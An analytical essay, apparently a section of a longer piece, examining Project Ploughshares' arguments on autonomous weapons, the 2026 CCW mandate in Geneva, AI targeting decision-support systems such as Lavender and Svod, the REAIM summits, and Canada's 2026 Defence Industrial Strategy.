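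The dispute over autonomous weapons is partly empirical, and nobody has good data on it yet. The New York Times article on Zaporizhzhia, which the Uruguayan newspaper El País published in Spanish as *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), contrasts the Red Cross's firm opposition with the view of experts who consider these weapons safer. Keeping a human in charge also has a military disadvantage that Project Ploughshares says little about. A drone that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army under heavy jamming may have to choose between a working drone and human control.

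The institute's case for a treaty is weakest against the objection that rivals will not comply, which none of the five replies in *5 Misconceptions* addresses. The closest is the passage on how the weapons will spread, where Marijan and Jaramillo write that anyone who covets these systems "will find a way to acquire them". They mean this as a reason to stop armies from developing the weapons, but it also suggests that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. They recommend learning from existing controls on dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses), but these have not worked well against Russia. The minicomputer costs a few hundred dollars, and although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, buyers there can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

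A treaty could still be worth having without Russia, because it could give courts a clear rule and discourage companies and governments that care about their reputation. The precedent is the 1997 landmine ban, which Canada led and which Russia, China and the United States never joined. But an army facing Russian drones would want more than these benefits before giving up its own.

### Canada's position

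Canada has spoken in favour of a ban since 2019 but has done little to bring one about. When Ploughshares joined the campaign, the new Liberal government had not published a national policy on autonomous weapons, according to Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016). Project Ploughshares wrote in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* that Canada had been "more an observer than a participant" in the UN talks since they began in 2014.

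That seemed to change on December 13, 2019. The prime minister's mandate letter to the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told him to work with other countries towards a ban on developing or using fully autonomous weapons. Cesar Jaramillo, then the institute's executive director, welcomed the decision in The Ploughshares Monitor's *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020). About 30 countries supported a ban at the time. (The Centre for Peace Advancement had written in 2018 that 26 countries "have banned" the weapons, but these countries had only called for a ban.)

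From the start, the institute expected resistance from the Department of National Defence, which might not want limits on new technology. It also noted that Australia, Britain, France, Germany and the United States had reasons to prefer something weaker than a ban. On February 21, 2020, Champagne gave a speech on his foreign policy priorities and did not mention autonomous weapons or disarmament. Canada's defence policy promised only "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, without saying what was appropriate, and the Monitor urged the government to decide how much human control it wanted.

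Marijan (2021) was still calling for a ban a year after the mandate letter, in *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. In February 2023 she published another article, *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* Meanwhile, the government's interest in AI grew for other reasons. Policy Options (2025) describes how Prime Minister Mark Carney created a cabinet post for AI while sharply raising defence spending, and predicts that the government's interests in AI and defence will converge in AI-assisted weapons.

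Martin calls Canada's position in 2026 "studied ambiguity". The government says it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and its diplomats have contributed papers on algorithmic bias and on rules based on humanitarian law. But it has avoided concrete support for negotiating binding obligations and has put no meaningful limits on its own military AI. Martin finds this understandable but thinks it should end, because the draft rules under discussion closely match what Canada says it wants. If so, Canada is probably more worried about being bound, or about offending allies, than about the content of the rules.

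### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2016. The talks made little progress for years, and during one pause Marijan urged governments to resume them quickly in Project Ploughshares' *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons—now*.

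In 2023 the CCW's members told the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The experts produced a draft called the "rolling text", which they continue to revise. According to Martin, a group of 42 states, including Brazil, supported negotiating on the basis of this text in September 2025, and by March 2026 more than 70 states did, over half the membership.

The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand to start negotiating rules. Canada was not among them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed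 this. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on November 21 with a compromise under which states will "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had refused the word "negotiate". The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, which is roughly the two-tier structure that Ploughshares and many others had proposed.

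The mandate is a real but small step. The members had never before agreed to produce an instrument, but Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin by 2026, and the same countries can still block the result in 2028. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and one diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The press coverage quoted the campaign, Human Rights Watch and other advocates, but not Ploughshares.

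Some observers and former military officials now say that states should consider leaving the CCW and working on a treaty in a forum where no single country has a veto. The Monitor suggested the same in spring 2020 and expressed hope that Canada would lead.

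## Its analysis of AI in targeting, command and the defence industry

The treaty Ploughshares proposed in 2024 would do little about AI decision-support systems, which leave the final approval to a person. These systems were the first concern in Ploughshares' April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, and they have become a main subject of Branka Marijan's writing.

Marijan had already looked beyond autonomous weapons in a report that Project Ploughshares published in September 2021, on the principles Canada's allies were adopting for military AI in general. In *Q&A*, an interview from summer 2025, she asked Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, how the wider debate had changed. Nadibaidze replied that many researchers had become more interested in how soldiers work with AI than in how "killer robots" might replace them. The war in Ukraine had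 given them more to study. Governments, meanwhile, had drifted away from arms control towards "responsible AI", a collection of non-binding principles and standards. That shift is a setback for an institute campaigning for a treaty, but it also made it risky to work only on a treaty.

### From data to a decision

Marijan describes how the software changes command in "The Autonomous Conductor?", which Project Ploughshares published in spring 2026. The software combines data from drones, sensors and soldiers' reports into one picture of the battlefield. It then narrows the options, for instance by putting some targets ahead of others, and recommends what to do. A person approves or rejects the recommendation.

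Marijan argues that even when a commander formally makes the decision, the software may already have settled much of it by selecting the options. She cites researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who note that people find it hard to pursue an alternative when a system offers them only one option or a few. The title of her article compares a commander to the conductor of an orchestra, and she worries that commanders will keep their position while something else sets the pace.

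Marijan's main example is Svod, a Russian system that analysts say the army has begun to introduce. It appears to combine drone footage, reconnaissance and battlefield reports into a shared picture for commanders and front-line units. Russian officers had often failed to make decisions in time, partly because the army concentrated authority at the top, and Svod is meant to let lower-ranking officers find and hit targets faster. Marijan does not present it as especially advanced, and the United States and several other countries have more sophisticated systems. The American systems aim to connect all branches of the military in a single network, whereas Svod is less centralised.

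The example of Svod shows why armies want this software more clearly than it shows the harm. Marijan relies on analysts' accounts of Svod's design and cites no case in which it led to a wrongful strike.

### Where the process fails

A commander may trust the software too much, especially when there is little time, which is known as automation bias. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, two researchers whom Marijan cites, add a bias towards action, meaning that people tend to do something even when waiting would be wiser. The two biases probably reinforce each other, because an officer who holds back after the software recommends a strike has to justify both rejecting the recommendation and letting a target go.

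Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. One unit may have supplied the data, a company may have written the software, and an officer somewhere else may have approved the result. Nobody chooses the victim of a fully autonomous weapon, whereas here the officer approved the choice but may have had no practical way of checking it.

Finally, an enemy can feed the system false data or break into it. Combining sources should help, since a fake signal from one sensor may conflict with data from the others. But if the false data gets through, the picture, the list of options and the recommendation will all reflect it, and a reviewer looking at the same screen will have nothing to check them against.

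The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, likewise warns of bias, blurred accountability and a possible decline in military skills. Such a decline could weaken the main safeguard over time, because officers who rarely assess targets themselves will get worse at noticing the software's errors.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Marijan supports them with other researchers' arguments and reports from current wars rather than measurements. Her article gives no figures for how often officers using the software approve a bad target, or how often they would have picked one without it.

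### Twenty seconds

Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) names the two best-known examples, Lavender and Gospel, which are targeting systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Press reports say Lavender picks out people and Gospel picks out buildings. Both count as decision support because a person must approve the targets. The institute fears that people approve them without properly scrutinising them.

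Marijan cites reports that people made some targeting decisions in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one reviewer could review 180 targets an hour. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, to take a hypothetical rate, the reviewer would have to catch 18 mistakes an hour without knowing where they were. Twenty seconds may be long enough to check that a name matches a file, but it is too short to ask where the intelligence came from or who else is in the house.

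The 20-second figure comes from press reports and describes the fastest decisions, not the average, and other people may have examined some of the targets earlier. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers rejected a recommendation. Ploughshares complains in its submission that there is little transparency about this, or about whether the reviewers understood how the software reached its conclusions. A rejection rate would also need to be compared with the software's error rate, because rejecting 2 percent of recommendations would be alarming if 20 percent were wrong.

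Nadibaidze told Marijan that researchers should be careful with battlefield information they cannot fully verify, although she thinks it reveals general trends, such as faster decisions and too much trust in the software. She also stressed that armies use technology within their own political and institutional settings. The reports from Gaza are therefore evidence of what can happen under one army's rules, but they do not show that the same software would have the same effect in Canada.

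### Can it protect civilians?

There is a serious case for decision support. In Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026), the Canadian defence scientist Aren Hunter expects operators to receive more and more data until they "hit a ceiling". The company Thales has developed a tool called Cognitive Shadow to help them cope. People also make mistakes when they are tired and have too much to read, and software that detects a school next to a target could prevent one.

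Marijan mentions the promise of better accuracy and fewer civilian deaths, but does not really examine it. Whether AI fulfils that promise depends a lot on what an army does with the time it saves. An army that carries out 10 strikes a day might get 2 of them wrong. If new software halves its error rate but also lets it carry out 40 strikes a day, it will get 4 wrong, and more civilians will die. If the army instead keeps to 10 strikes and spends the extra time on checking, the software will save lives. So neither a test of accuracy nor a warning about bias is enough to show whether the software will reduce civilian deaths.

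Marijan responds by asking whether the speed is necessary. She quotes Professor Zena Assaad on the "fabricated fear of falling behind". The fear is surely justified sometimes, as Russian officers discovered when they reacted too slowly. Marijan also cites research on orchestras in which conductors with more control got better results. This is the weakest evidence in the article, and it is hard to reconcile with her account of Svod, in which too much central control was one of the Russian army's problems.

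She is more convincing on escalation. In a crisis between two armed states, deciding faster leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false, and accurate targeting does not help if the decision to attack was a mistake.

### What it asked the UN for

In its April 2025 submission, Ploughshares raises three concerns. The first is the use of AI to support decisions in targeting, early warning, surveillance and the command of nuclear weapons. Ploughshares wants states to agree on norms, regulations and training requirements so that operators understand the software, resist automation bias and take a genuine part in the decision.

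Training seems a weak remedy for the problem the institute describes, because a well-trained reviewer would still have only 20 seconds for a review. The submission does not propose a minimum review time, a limit on how many targets one person may approve, or a duty to record and publish rejections, although it criticises the fact that nobody knows the rejection rate. Compliance with rules like these would be easier to check than whether somebody's involvement was "genuine".

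The second concern is dual-use technology. Armies can adapt civilian AI without testing it properly, and armed groups can obtain some of it too. Ploughshares recommends export controls, assessments of a technology's likely impact, and talks that include companies and civil society. Export controls did not keep Wescam's sensors out of Nagorno-Karabakh, and software is much easier to copy than sensors are.

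The third concern is that many states lack the experts and money to take a meaningful part in negotiations. The institute asks governments to work with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on training, and asks scientists to produce accessible teaching material. It also wanted the next REAIM summit, in Spain, to hold sessions for officials from poorly resourced states. This is the most modest request and probably the easiest to meet. It is also practical, because governments can hardly negotiate rules for targeting systems they do not understand.

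### Middle powers and the summit in Spain

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend, and states can endorse a non-binding text at the end of each summit. The third summit took place in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
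|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

In summer 2026 Project Ploughshares published Marijan's account of the summit, which counts 35 endorsing states. The host government's list, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45, including Canada, which is still clearly fewer than at Seoul. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, says that 85 states attended, which means many attended but chose not to endorse even a voluntary document.

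Disagreement with the text may not have been the only reason countries declined to sign. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Marijan considers the American withdrawal more significant than China's absence. The United States had used the first summit to launch its own declaration on military AI, and now appears to have quietly shelved it.

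The text was also thin. According to RSIS, it took up only two of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that REAIM had set up. It left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to share knowledge. Ploughshares had raised the subjects of human control over nuclear weapons and knowledge-sharing among experts in its submission to the UN ten months earlier. It is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

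Marijan nevertheless thinks countries such as Canada should do more. Funding for the Pentagon's office for drone warfare is set to rise from US$226 million in 2026 to US$54 billion in 2027, and a few companies and countries control most of the chips, computing power and advanced models. A middle power that tries to develop military AI alone will probably fail. It may have more influence if it joins with others.

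She proposes that middle powers work on two tracks. They would keep pressing for rules in UN forums, so that the largest military powers do not settle the matter alone. Meanwhile, smaller coalitions would agree on what to demand when they buy military AI, what to expect of the soldiers who use it, and how to keep people accountable from a system's design to its retirement. These coalitions could act without waiting for a consensus, either through REAIM or outside it.

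The UN track alone would leave a gap in the regulation of military AI. The new Geneva mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it may well not cover software that leaves final approval to a person. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor a separate General Assembly process on military AI, but it has so far led only to resolutions and informal talks.

Procurement looks like the most promising part of the plan. If ten countries refused to buy a targeting system unless it recorded every recommendation and every human response, a company that wanted their business would have a reason to add this feature. The rule would then work through a contract, and an army could use the records to see how often its officers disagree with the system's recommendations. Marijan does not go into this much detail, and ten middle powers may be too small a market to influence American suppliers.

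Critics can fairly object that voluntary rules restrain only those who accept them. Marijan came close to saying this in her 2021 Project Ploughshares report, *Charting the way forward*, where she wrote that the real test of such commitments would be how states then behaved and whether adversaries engaged. The A Coruña text fails the second part of that test, because China, the United States, Russia and Israel are all missing from the Spanish list. Russian and Israeli systems are Marijan's main examples of the danger.

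The rules could still change the behaviour of countries that accept them. Canada usually fights alongside allies and shares information with them, so it has an interest in how those allies check a target even if Russia never signs anything. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, whom Marijan cites, also think REAIM could develop practical confidence-building measures without the two largest powers. These are reasonable grounds for voluntary standards, but such standards are a poor substitute for rules that bind an enemy. Nadibaidze thinks a binding treaty is unlikely for now unless a limited group of willing states adopts one.

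It is also uncertain how independently Canada can act. Fen Osler Hampson of Carleton University, writing for the CDA Institute (2026), describes the country as caught in a "middle power trap" that limits its freedom. Coalitions, however, suit the government's general approach to AI. In *Canada's AI Playbook*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from November 2026, Canada's UN ambassador David Lametti explains why the government prefers coalitions on particular issues. After a consultation in Ottawa in January 2026, Marijan concluded that Canada would need to spend more on diplomacy and specialised expertise to have real influence.

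Canada could also start with its own policy. Policy Options has called for a public directive on military AI with rules for testing, use and accountability, and for a promise not to use AI-assisted weapons that attack people without a human decision. The promise alone would permit a system like Lavender, since a person formally approves each attack. The directive would matter more than the promise, provided it specified what a proper decision involves.

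### The Defence Industrial Strategy

Meanwhile, Canada is paying companies to develop the technology. On February 17, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney released the Government of Canada's *Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026), which comes with $6.6 billion. Three days later, Trade Minister Maninder Sidhu promoted it in Waterloo, where the institute is based, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada advances Defence Industrial Strategy to strengthen security, sovereignty and prosperity* (2026).

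The government argues that a country which cannot equip its own forces is not fully sovereign. This is particularly true of software, because a foreign supplier can keep some control over a modern weapon after the sale by withholding the updates or technical information it needs. The government therefore lists AI, secure cloud computing and autonomous systems among the capabilities it wants to build in Canada. Small and mid-sized firms will get $244 million to develop defence and dual-use technology. Over ten years the government hopes to create 125,000 jobs, award 70 percent of defence purchases to Canadian firms and raise defence exports by half.

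In the summer 2026 Monitor, Marijan and Jessica Stewart, a fellow at the Canadian Maritime Security Network, agree that dual-use technology can bring economic benefits and that a country with a weak economy will struggle to defend itself. But they object that Ottawa is funding innovation before deciding what it needs, including whether its priority is to watch the Arctic, share intelligence within NATO or deter a major war. They warn that public money may therefore go to technology that Canada's forces cannot use, or to start-ups that larger foreign companies then buy.

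This criticism is partly unfair. The strategy does require a "sovereign capability" to be critical to defending Canada, a present or potential Canadian strength, and something allies want. It also promises to protect Canadian ownership of inventions. But the resulting list has ten categories, ranging from ammunition and icebreakers to quantum sensors and space launch, and is too long to settle many priorities.

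Marijan and Stewart also ask who will be accountable when a system fails. The strategy does not settle this for AI, and it sets no rules for human control over the systems it will fund. The government could put such rules in military doctrine instead, but companies are already designing products with this funding in mind. *AI on the Horizon* (2026), from Signal49, another Canadian research body, likewise calls for human oversight and safeguards as the plan goes ahead.

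Kelsey Gallagher's criticism of the export target contains an error, though his complaint about weak oversight is still valid. In spring 2026 he told readers of the Monitor that the government would reach the target partly by speeding up export permits. The strategy mentions faster permits only in an annex that summarises what companies and others had asked for. Its commitments are a new export unit, more trade commissioners and teams to pursue large contracts.

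Marijan and Stewart's most original point is that governments may endanger other users of commercial data centres by running military software in them. Military AI increasingly depends on these centres, which also serve hospitals, banks and shops. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if an army makes effective use of it. On March 1, 2026, drones reportedly targeted three Amazon data centres in the Gulf region during fighting in the Middle East. The researchers Yasmin Afina and Federico Mantellassi consider it one of the first known attacks of this kind. Separate military data centres would reduce the danger, but governments would lose some of the savings that make dual-use technology attractive.
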